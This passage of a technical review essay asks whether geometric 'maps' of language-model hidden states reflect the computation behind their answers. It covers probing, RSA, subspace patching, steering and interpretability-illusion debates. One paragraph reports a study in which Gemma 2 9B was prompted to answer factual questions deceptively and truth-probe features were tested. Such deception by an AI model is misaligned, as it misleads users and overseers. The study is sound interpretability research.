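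There are several possible reasons for this. If the model's errors are concentrated in a few subjects, the questions it gets wrong will be more alike, and their vectors closer together, even if dispersion has no effect on the answers. The final-layer vector may also reflect the answer the model is about to give. If so, the vectors would spread out when the model confidently chooses different options and stay close together when it is uncertain. The probability the model assigns to its chosen answer would therefore be a better baseline than its perplexity on the question.

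Li and colleagues also compared models by their "dispersion gap", which is the average distance between the output vectors of different digits plus the average distance between the vectors of digits and those of everyday words. Among Qwen models of the same size, those with a larger gap scored higher on MATH, a test of math problems.

The main text states that the gap ranks all the Qwen models perfectly, but the appendix results contradict this. Across the eight models listed there, the rank correlation between gap and score is 0.43 with Euclidean distance and 0.14 with cosine distance. By either measure, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 49.8 per cent had a larger gap than a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 93.9 per cent. The gap may help in choosing between versions of one model, but not between models of different sizes.

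The correlation was much higher, at 0.90 for mathematics and 0.95 for code, across 30 copies of one model saved during its training. But any quantity that grows steadily during training will correlate with scores that improve over the same period.

Changing the training gives better evidence that the spread of the vectors matters. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model with a penalty for dispersed vectors, its perplexity after 1,000 steps was 101.7, compared with 83.0 without the penalty. Rewarding dispersion instead lowered perplexity only from 83.0 to 82.0. Crowding the vectors together therefore harms prediction, but the experiment doesn't show which concepts need to be far apart.

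### Grid puzzles

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the item-level question because it examines how models represent particular reasoning problems. The problems are puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the model sees three pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to new grids.

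A program generated 1,600 puzzles covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count". It built each from a layout (which shapes are in the grid), a selector (which of them change) and an action (what happens to them). For example, a puzzle might show a hollow rectangle with small markers inside and around it, select the ones inside, and recolour them green. Replacing the selector with "objects above a reference object" would turn it into a puzzle about above and below.

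The researchers took the hidden state at the end of the third example, averaged it over eight sets of examples for the same puzzle, and mean-centred the results. To measure grouping by action, they calculated how often a puzzle was closer to one with the same action than to one with a different action; chance would give 50 per cent. They did the same for layout, selector and concept.

In Qwen3.5 27B, the early layers grouped puzzles mainly by layout. Grouping by action then grew stronger and peaked at 73.4 per cent in layer 39, compared with 64.5 for concept, 62.5 for layout and 57.7 for selector in the same layer. When the researchers compared only puzzles with similar grids, the peak for action fell to 71.6 per cent, so the visible features they measured explain little of the grouping by action.

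The model's main categories are operations such as recolouring, removing and moving, so a researcher who assumed that the model used the benchmark's 16 concepts would have drawn the wrong map.

Stronger grouping by action did not reliably go with better performance:

| Model | Peak grouping by action (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.4 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.9 | 45.4 |
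| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.7 | 32.9 |
| VARC | 86.2 | 17.6 |

VARC has only 18 million parameters, and the researchers trained it from scratch on the three examples of each puzzle. It learns one vector per puzzle, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, it shows that a model can have a tidy map and answer poorly. Training it on 24 examples per puzzle raised its accuracy to 77.4 per cent, which suggests that three examples were enough to sort the puzzles by action but not to learn the exact rules.

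One possible reason is that a model can know the action, such as recolouring, but apply it to the wrong objects. Consistent with this, all the models grouped puzzles only weakly by selector. But if this were the main problem, we might expect puzzles about selecting objects to be harder, yet Qwen3.5 27B did slightly better on concepts that mainly concern selection (66 per cent) than on those that mainly concern actions (61 per cent).

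Accuracy varied greatly between concepts, from 83 per cent for "center" to 33 per cent for "count" in the same model. However, the main results report accuracy and grouping separately, so they don't show whether the model is more likely to solve a puzzle whose vector lies close to those of other puzzles with the same action. Mondorf and colleagues describe the link between the representations and behaviour as correlational and propose interventions to test it.

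### Inferring that a rule has changed

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, compare successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task. On each trial, a model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and is told whether it was correct. Every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct answers reverse without warning. After one mistake on "baf", a model that has learned that the answers reverse together can also change its answer for "teq", while a model that has only memorised separate answers has to relearn each word.

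The researchers ran about 30 sessions with each of eleven open models. After the first trial following each reversal, they checked the model's answer to the next word it had not yet seen under the new rule. They counted a session as showing inference if these answers were right significantly more often than chance.

They then examined whether the hidden states represented the current rule in the same way for every word. Suppose "baf" is at (0, 0) under one rule and (0, 1) under the other, while "teq" is at (3, 0) and (3, 1). Changing the rule moves both words in the same direction, so the cosine between the two movements, called the parallelism score, is 1. A classifier trained only on "baf" to tell the rules apart would also work for "teq". If changing the rule moved "teq" from (3, 0) to (4, 0) instead, the score would be 0 and the classifier would fail on "teq".

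The average parallelism score was 0.50 in sessions with inference and 0.41 in the other sessions. Classifiers trained on two of the words and tested on the other two identified the rule 85 per cent of the time in sessions with inference and 75 per cent of the time in the others. The word's identity could be read almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so the difference was specific to the rule.

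This is more informative than a comparison of benchmark scores, but model size could still explain part of it, because larger models showed inference more often and also tended to have more regular representations of the rule. Comparing successful and unsuccessful sessions of the same model would remove this effect. An item-level version would test whether the hidden state just before a trial predicts the answer on that trial.

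Zeng and Wang also trained the models on example sessions, which raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent and the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64. The training did not target parallel directions, so these emerged as the models learned the task.

In the reverse experiment, they trained the models only to make such directions parallel, without training them to predict the sessions' text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 per cent, and accuracy on the first test of inference after a reversal rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Accuracy rose by 0.21 when the training targeted the higher layers. It rose by only 0.05 when the training targeted the lower layers, and that gain was not statistically significant.

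This is good evidence that the training improved inference, but weaker evidence that parallel directions were the reason. The researchers had to sort the hidden states by which rule applied to calculate the training objective, so the models may have learned to represent the rule more clearly in general. Training also changes the weights, which can affect much besides the geometry. A control that used the same labels to make the rule readable, without making the directions parallel, would help separate these explanations.

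### Designing an item-level test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a map of animals predicts a model's reasoning about them. A suitable question would be: "All mammals have enzyme Q7 and no fish has it. Does a whale have enzyme Q7?" The enzyme is invented, so the model has to rely on what it knows about whales. The map's prediction is a margin:

margin = similarity to the right category − similarity to the wrong category

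If "whale" has a similarity of 0.40 to "mammal" and 0.55 to "fish", its margin is −0.15, and the map predicts a mistake. If "dog" has a similarity of 0.62 to "mammal" and 0.30 to "fish", its margin is 0.32, and the map predicts a correct answer.

The researcher should use one set of concepts to choose the layer, prompt and similarity measure before testing the map on others, including new categories such as fruits and vegetables. The vectors should come from a prompt that doesn't contain the test question, since a hidden state just before the answer may reveal what the model is about to say. Transitive inference problems and others that state a new order in the prompt need a separate test because the model may use that order instead of the one in the map.

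One answer per question is not enough to show whether a model can apply a rule reliably. Qwen3.5 27B solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93 per cent of the ARC-style puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. The researcher should ask each question in several wordings and reverse the categories in half of them, so that a habit of answering "yes" doesn't affect the result. The task also has to be hard, so that the model makes enough mistakes to test whether the map predicts them.

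The next step is to find out what the map adds to simpler predictors. Models may do better on common words, and simple word vectors may also place "whale" near "fish". A logistic regression can include all three:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × map margin + b₂ × word-vector margin + b₃ × log word frequency

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. If b₀ is 1, b₁ is 8 and the other two coefficients are 0, p is 0.45 for the whale and 0.97 for the dog. The researcher fits the coefficients on the first set of concepts, with and without the map margin, and compares the two versions on the test concepts.

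A convenient score is how often p is higher for a question the model got right than for one it got wrong. Chance would give 0.5. If the score is 0.70 without the map and 0.71 with it, the map adds almost nothing, even if its margins correlate strongly with the answers. Researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole concepts rather than single questions.

Predicting a model's errors from other models' maps is a stricter baseline. Schiekiera and colleagues found that a model's own answers added little to other models' maps when predicting its hidden states, and they may also add little when predicting its mistakes. If Gemma's map predicts Llama's errors as well as Llama's own map does, the maps probably identify animals that are difficult for models in general. The best evidence that a map reflects what a particular model computes would be that it predicts errors only that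 model makes. For example, it might place whales among the fish for the only model that reasons about whales as fish.

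## Why an accurate map can misdescribe the computation

A map may fail to predict a model's reasoning even if researchers measure every distance correctly. Many different arrangements of vectors can support the same computation, and the distances in any one arrangement may mostly reflect features that have little effect on the answer.

### Different arrangements with the same outputs

The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and nothing nonlinear between them. The matrix W1 turns the input x into a hidden vector, and W2 turns the hidden vector into the output:

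output = W2 W1 x

For any invertible matrix A, replacing W1 with A W1 and W2 with W2 A⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because W2 A⁻¹ A W1 x = W2 W1 x. But the replacement multiplies each hidden vector W1 x by A.

For example, let W1 be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and let two concepts have the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hidden vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. If A is [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.71. Changing the top-right entry of A to 10 makes it 0.995, and changing that entry to −10 makes it −0.995. All these networks give the same output for every input, but a researcher would map the two concepts as unrelated, nearly identical or nearly opposite depending on the network, and each map would be accurate for its own network.

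*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible in such a network. In one example, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and some weights that solve this task arrange the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant.

They then changed each network's weights step by step while ensuring that it still solved the same task. In the least constrained networks, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks compared computed the same function or different ones. A linear readout fitted to the hidden vectors at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs had not changed. A probe trained on one version of a model could therefore stop working on a later version that behaves identically.

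Some constraints do tie the arrangement to the task. Accuracy on new data is not one of them, and neither is robustness to noise in the inputs, because both depend only on the product W2 W1. Robustness to noise in the weights is different. Noise in W1 reaches the output through W2, and the hidden vectors multiply any noise in W2. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error therefore grows with

‖H‖² + ‖W2‖²

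where H contains the hidden vectors for the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If W2 is also the identity in the two-concept example, this sum is 2 + 2 = 4 for the original arrangement and 3 + 3 = 6 after the change that raised the cosine to 0.71. The lowest possible value is 4, and only rotations and mirror images of the original arrangement reach it. Weight noise thus favours networks that keep these two concepts at right angles.

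In the hierarchy task, all the networks that best resist weight noise have the same similarity table, in which items close together in the hierarchy have similar vectors. The networks with the smallest possible weights also share a single table, but theirs mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. RSA therefore rates the two kinds of network as less than perfectly similar, even if they compute the same function.

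Nonlinear functions between layers rule out most choices of A, but the hidden vectors can still be rearranged in many ways without changing the network's predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden vectors of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit for every training image. A simpler method is to add neurons with zero outgoing weights, which changes the distances between hidden vectors without affecting any output. As in the linear case, most such rearrangements made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

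A related result applies to the last step of language models, where scores come from dot products. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) start from a known theorem. Under a mild condition, if two models assign exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one model's final states into the other's. They prove that when the probabilities are only almost the same, the final states can be far from linearly related. For example, if two models are both nearly certain that an image shows a truck, their probabilities hardly depend on whether the truck vectors lie next to those for ships or those for horses.

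Something similar happened in two training runs of an image classifier that reached nearly equal test losses. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in the other. Their final vectors were only two numbers long, which leaves little room for each category to be near all its natural neighbours. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar vectors, so the problem may be milder in large models.

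### Features of unequal strength

A network can use two features equally and still represent one much more strongly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes small networks that learned to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists, but the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5 per cent, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

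The networks did use the weaker signal. The researchers calculated how the hidden vector differs when a feature is present, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test item without changing its answer about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the vector, as expected from the feature's smaller variance.

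Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the variance over several patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all these patterns, the imbalance disappeared.

Features that were rare in the training data also accounted for less variance, as did features that appeared later in a transformer's output. But some image networks had the opposite bias, representing shape more strongly than colour even though colour was easier to learn. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias with a fixed rule.

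A small example shows what this does to a map. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 3 or −3 depending on the topic, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on whether the sentence contains a negation:

- "the cat is asleep" (3, 1)
- "the cat is not asleep" (3, −1)
- "the truck is parked" (−3, 1)

The cosine is 0.8 between the two sentences about the cat and −0.8 between the two sentences without a negation. The next layer can read the negation perfectly from the sign of the second coordinate, and a larger weight can make up for that coordinate's small size. The two sentences about the cat are close together on the map, but they require opposite answers to the question of whether the cat is asleep.

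Common methods of analysis are also biased toward easy features. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, as a PCA plot does, a network could still output the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four directions. A regression can also account for most of the variance in a network's vectors without capturing the hard feature.

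RSA scored a network trained on both features as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. It also scored some networks trained on the same hard tasks as less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine gave similar results.

Whitening would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that only two directions in the two-feature network ultimately affect its output, and whitening would amplify the others too. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually use the same biased methods to choose what to change. They may therefore confirm that every feature they found matters and still miss an important one.

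### Computing on scrambled codes

Some computations have no easily readable structure. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy version encodes a whole number m below 33 as the remainder of m³ after division by 33. The codes for 4 and 5 are 31 and 26. Their product, 806, leaves a remainder of 14. Raising 14 to the seventh power and taking the remainder again decodes it to 20, which is 4 × 5. The result is correct, but the codes do not preserve the order of the numbers. For example, the code for 2 is 8, which is closer to the code for 7 (13) than to the code for 3 (27).

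The toy version can only multiply, but full schemes can combine additions and multiplications in any way. A map of a full scheme's codes would look meaningless even though the scheme computes systematically with them. Real homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical limits like this may lead neural networks to use simpler codes. So the example proves that a computation doesn't need readable structure, but it isn't evidence that language models scramble their concepts this way.

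### Information the model does not need

Two studies from 2020 established that the opposite problem, readable but unused information, occurs in trained language networks.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a network trained on the full data, replacing these with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

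In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from the model's last layer. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until new probes did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT could still identify the word at each position, compared with 94 per cent of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

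| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could find the boundaries of phrases, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at identifying words. Across the six properties in the study, a small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. In this test, the input included the word BERT had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so BERT may use them slightly in that case. It may also use them in earlier layers.

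A single network can show both kinds of mismatch between what probes can read and what affects the answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image transformer that counts objects. In the last layers, probes read the count from the vectors at an object's position with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying in these vectors from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same positions, but copying a vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. Researchers who exclude a layer because probes do poorly there could therefore miss where the computation happens.

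In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2 9B when prompts told the model to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely they matched the direction of a truth probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for 16 random features. The probe's features had some effect on the answer, but their closeness to the probe was a poor guide to how much.

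*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn such results into general rules. It proposes five principles, drawing on similar mistakes in neuroscience. It distinguishes information that is represented from information that is used, and evidence that a part matters from evidence of what the part does. For example, temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, but after permanent damage to the region the birds recover. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so its effect does not show what the region itself does.

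Some real models answer calendar and number questions with a different algorithm from the one their map suggests. Hu, Jiang and colleagues recommend stating which operation a part of the model performs, then predicting what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged.

### Why trained networks may be less arbitrary

Researchers built the elephants by hand, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. Braun and colleagues found that a digit network trained from small starting weights had a similarity table that reflected the digits. Training might therefore produce an informative arrangement even though many others would work.

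Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show how this could happen in chains of linear layers. Most of the best solutions in these networks do not share a geometry, for the same reason as in the example with A. But stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, updates the weights using small random batches of data, which acts roughly like a penalty on large gradients. Gradients measure how strongly the error responds to each weight, and multiplying by A changes them even when it leaves every output the same.

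Ignoring rotation and overall scale, only one geometry has the smallest penalty in their model. Networks of different widths and depths should therefore arrive at the same map, even if their inputs are encoded differently. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports that two six-layer networks, trained separately on differently transformed images of digits, had perfectly matching geometry at every pair of layers.

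The proof depends on conditions that language models don't meet. The result fails if the networks are trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, or if their data contain different features. This doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues' finding that the smallest weights give a single similarity table, because their comparison used the same inputs throughout. With weight decay, the table also depends on how the inputs are encoded. In the ideal case, every layer has the same map because the middle layers do little meaningful computation, but in language models the map changes from layer to layer. Ziyin and Chuang put the alignment between real models at about 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

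A model may not compute with the geometry of its representations, even if training completely determines that geometry, because word counts alone can produce shapes like the circle of months. Agreement between models doesn't show that they compute with the geometry either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may converge because only some representations are efficient to compute with, or because the same easy features dominate all of them.

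Several observations would strengthen the case that a language model's geometry reflects its computation:

- Models trained from different random starting weights have the same distances between concepts, using a comparison that allows only rotation and overall scaling. If they match only after a fitted linear map, they share information but not distances.
- Models trained on the same text for different tasks have different maps, and the differences follow the tasks. This would separate the effect of what a model computes from the effect of shared data.
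- Small random changes to the weights do more damage to a copy with rearranged hidden states than to the original. This would suggest that training had found an arrangement that resists weight noise, as in Braun and colleagues' digit networks.
- Across many features, those that take up more variance also affect the answers more when researchers remove them. The easy and hard features are a counterexample in small networks, but the relation might still hold on average in large ones.

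## Intervening on the mapped structure

Researchers usually test whether a model computes with a mapped structure by intervening on a subspace, such as the plane that contains the circle of months. A subspace consists of every point you can reach by adding up multiples of a few chosen directions.

### Removing, keeping, patching and steering

Choose r perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and make them the columns of a matrix W. The projection matrix is

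P = W Wᵀ

For any hidden state h, Ph is the part inside the subspace and h − Ph is the rest. With a single direction w, Ph is (w · h) w.

Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the current hidden state h is (2, 1, 5), and the hidden state h′ from a run with another prompt is (5, 5, 1). Then w · h is 2 and w · h′ is 7.

| Intervention | New hidden state | In the example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace | h − Ph | (0.8, −0.6, 5) | Necessity: does performance fall? |
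| Keep only the subspace | Ph | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | Sufficiency: does performance survive? |
| Patch it from another run | h + P(h′ − h) | (5, 5, 5) | Influence: does the answer move towards the other run's? |
| Steer by an amount a | h + a w | (2.6, 1.8, 5) for a = 1 | Influence: does the answer change as predicted? |

Removing the component means setting it to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model. A gentler version sets it to its average over many prompts.

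Almost any large change to a hidden state can make a model's answer wrong, so each of these tests needs to be repeated with random subspaces of the same dimension. Even this comparison may be too easy to pass. In a space of d dimensions, a random subspace of r dimensions contains on average r/d of a state's squared length, and a mapped subspace usually contains more because most methods tend to select directions with high variance. A stricter control would also match the size of the change that the mapped subspace makes to the hidden state. Patching should also be compared with copying the whole hidden state, and every intervention should leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

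### A conceptual subspace in Llama 3.1 70B

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied these tests to the reverse-dictionary task from the group's earlier comparison of 67 models. They looked for directions along which the concepts had matching values in all of layers 38 to 79. To decide how many to keep, they compared how closely the values matched before and after shuffling the concepts separately in each layer. This left 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions.

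They then spoiled the prompt in one of three ways, by putting the wrong descriptions in the 24 examples, the wrong words in the examples, or the wrong description in the final question. At one layer, they patched in the subspace's part of the hidden state from the intact prompt, and measured

recovery = (log p(patched) − log p(spoiled)) / (log p(intact) − log p(spoiled))

where p is the probability of the right word. At the best layers, recovery was 91 per cent for descriptions, 88 per cent for words and 98 per cent for the question. Random subspaces restored far less.

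These percentages are on a logarithmic scale, which makes recovery look more complete than it is. If corrupting the prompt lowers the probability of the right word from 0.8 to 0.001 and the patch raises it to 0.4, recovery is 90 per cent, although the word is only half as likely as it was with the original prompt.

Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all of the performance until the last layers. Removing it lowered performance but did not eliminate it. At the worst layers, the log-probability fell by more than 1, and a fall of 1 (in natural logarithms) takes a probability from 0.8 to 0.29. Performance fell less when the prompt contained more examples. So the subspace is sufficient at most of these layers and strongly influences the answer, but the model can do part of the task without it.

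The remaining performance has several possible sources. Some useful information lies outside the 1,180 dimensions, since removing a larger subspace of 2,048 dimensions reduced performance further. The model could also retrieve the removed information again, because Xu and colleagues changed only the last token's state, one layer at a time, and attention heads in later layers could still read the description's own tokens.

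Later layers may also compensate for a removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing the drop in the right answer's logit with what the removed component contributed. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to that logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Removing the head can also make later components work worse, so that the logit falls by more than 0.5.

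A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the model normally ignores a subspace. Researchers could narrow down the explanation by removing the subspace from all later layers at once and from the description's tokens. If the model still performed well, it would have to be using information outside the subspace.

The results were weaker in smaller models. In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as the conceptual one or better, and Xu and colleagues suggest that small models rely on more diffuse representations. But the conceptual subspace in that model has 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions. A random subspace of that size holds about 75 per cent of a typical hidden state, compared with 14 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B, so its success is not surprising. In Llama 3.1 8B the share is 31 per cent, and the gap between the two kinds of subspace was also narrower than in the 70B model.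 Some of the apparent effect of scale may come from the relative size of the subspaces.

None of these tests measures the distances between concepts on a map, because stretching the arrangement of concepts inside the subspace in any direction leaves P unchanged. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to testing them. They took the difference between the positions of two concepts, say "moon" minus "raisin", under one set of examples. They rotated this difference to match a second set of examples, using a rotation fitted on other concepts, and added it to the state for "raisin". At the best layer, this raised the log odds of "moon" against "raisin" by 17, nearly as much as a patch within the same set of examples.

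Since a rotation preserves distances and angles, the result is good evidence that the arrangement carries over from one prompt to another and that a concept's position determines the answer. But it doesn't show that the model uses the distances between concepts. The edit moves "raisin" to roughly where "moon" would be, which would work just as well if later layers only looked up the word for each position.

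### Steering along a curve

If concepts lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them can leave the region the model normally uses. Suppose the months lie on a circle. The straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from every month, whereas the path along the circle passes through February, March and so on.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the hidden states at the last token over all questions with the same answer. After reducing the states to 64 dimensions with PCA, they fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, meaning the probabilities it gave to each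 day and to everything else. They measured the distance between two outputs p and q as

distance(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

and added up small steps of this distance along the output curve. The table shows how strongly two measures of distance between hidden states correlated with these output distances.

| Task | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
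| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations for the curve are less impressive than they look, because the output distances are also measured along a curve. If two curves pass through the same items in the same order at fairly even intervals, the distances along both grow with the number of steps between items, whatever the curves' shapes. Even randomly scattered points would produce high correlations if both curves joined them in calendar order. The researchers took the order on the first curve from the hidden states for weekdays and months, so the model does arrange those in sequence, but they supplied the order themselves for letters and ages.

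They then replaced hidden states with 50 points along each path. Steering along the curve from one day to another moved the probability through the days in between. Steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths, unrelated tokens together received more probability than any single day. Over all four tasks, straight steering moved the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as curved steering did.

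Two features of the method favour the curve. The curve passes exactly through the average state for each day, so steering to the point for Tuesday, for example, patches in Tuesday's average state and gets "Tuesday". Curved steering also changed only the 64 PCA dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's hidden state, while straight steering replaced the whole state. Losing the rest of the state may have caused some of the odd outputs, and running both methods in the same 64 dimensions would show how many.

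A reverse experiment gives better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a sequence of normal outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For weekdays, the states they found followed the original curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Quite different states could have produced the same outputs, but the search mostly moved towards those the model normally produces.

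The main limitation is that the hidden states came from a late layer, 28 of 32, at the position where the model is about to answer. The researchers chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept, and they grouped the states by the correct answer. The curve therefore maps answers that are nearly ready, and Haim and McNamee had already found that similar states lead to similar predictions in late layers. The experiment shows that the curve affects which day the model names, but not that the model moves around a circle to work out what comes four days after Monday.

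A more demanding test would steer a concept in an earlier layer and measure the effect on an answer that isn't on the map. For example, a researcher could move the hidden state for "whale" from the fish towards the mammals in small steps, and check whether the model's answer about an enzyme found only in mammals changes at the point the map predicts. Steps of the same length in other directions would be the control.

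### Patches that open a dormant pathway

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a computation the model never otherwise uses. The patched state (5, 5, 5) in the first example combines parts of two runs, and perhaps no prompt would produce it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often create such states. Some are harmless because the difference has no effect on later layers, but others activate hidden pathways.

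Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output.

When the current input is 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Patching only the first number from a run with input 5 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching only the second number changes nothing. But patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the two, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. This direction therefore appears to be where the network stores its input, although the network normally uses only the third number.

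A similar case occurs in GPT-2, with sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the desired way. Patching along a DAS direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while copying the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output ignores shrank the reduction to 13.5 per cent, as expected if most of the effect came from a dormant pathway.

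Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that removing the part of a direction that the output ignores, as the test does, can lead it to reject good directions. In the tiny network, patching the third number correctly changes the output from 1 to 5, but with that part removed, the output reaches only 1.8.

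That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. The usual patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable here, but the reason is different from the one they give.

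They also object that patching along the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection, noting that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Both sides accept that the direction can influence the output. Someone checking a map needs to know whether it does so in ordinary runs, and the result for the whole layer suggests that it mostly doesn't.

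### Directions trained for their effect

The comparison with the whole state is useful more generally. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a trained direction can have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' hidden states, and let g record how strongly the output responds to each entry of the state. For small changes, patching along a direction v of length 1 has the effect

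effect(v) ≈ (g · v)(v · Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to g · Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction's effect can exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

Suppose Δ is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along Δ, the only direction in which the two runs differ. Patching along (0.92, 0.38), halfway between Δ and g, has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. Training that rewards a larger effect therefore moves the patched direction away from Δ.

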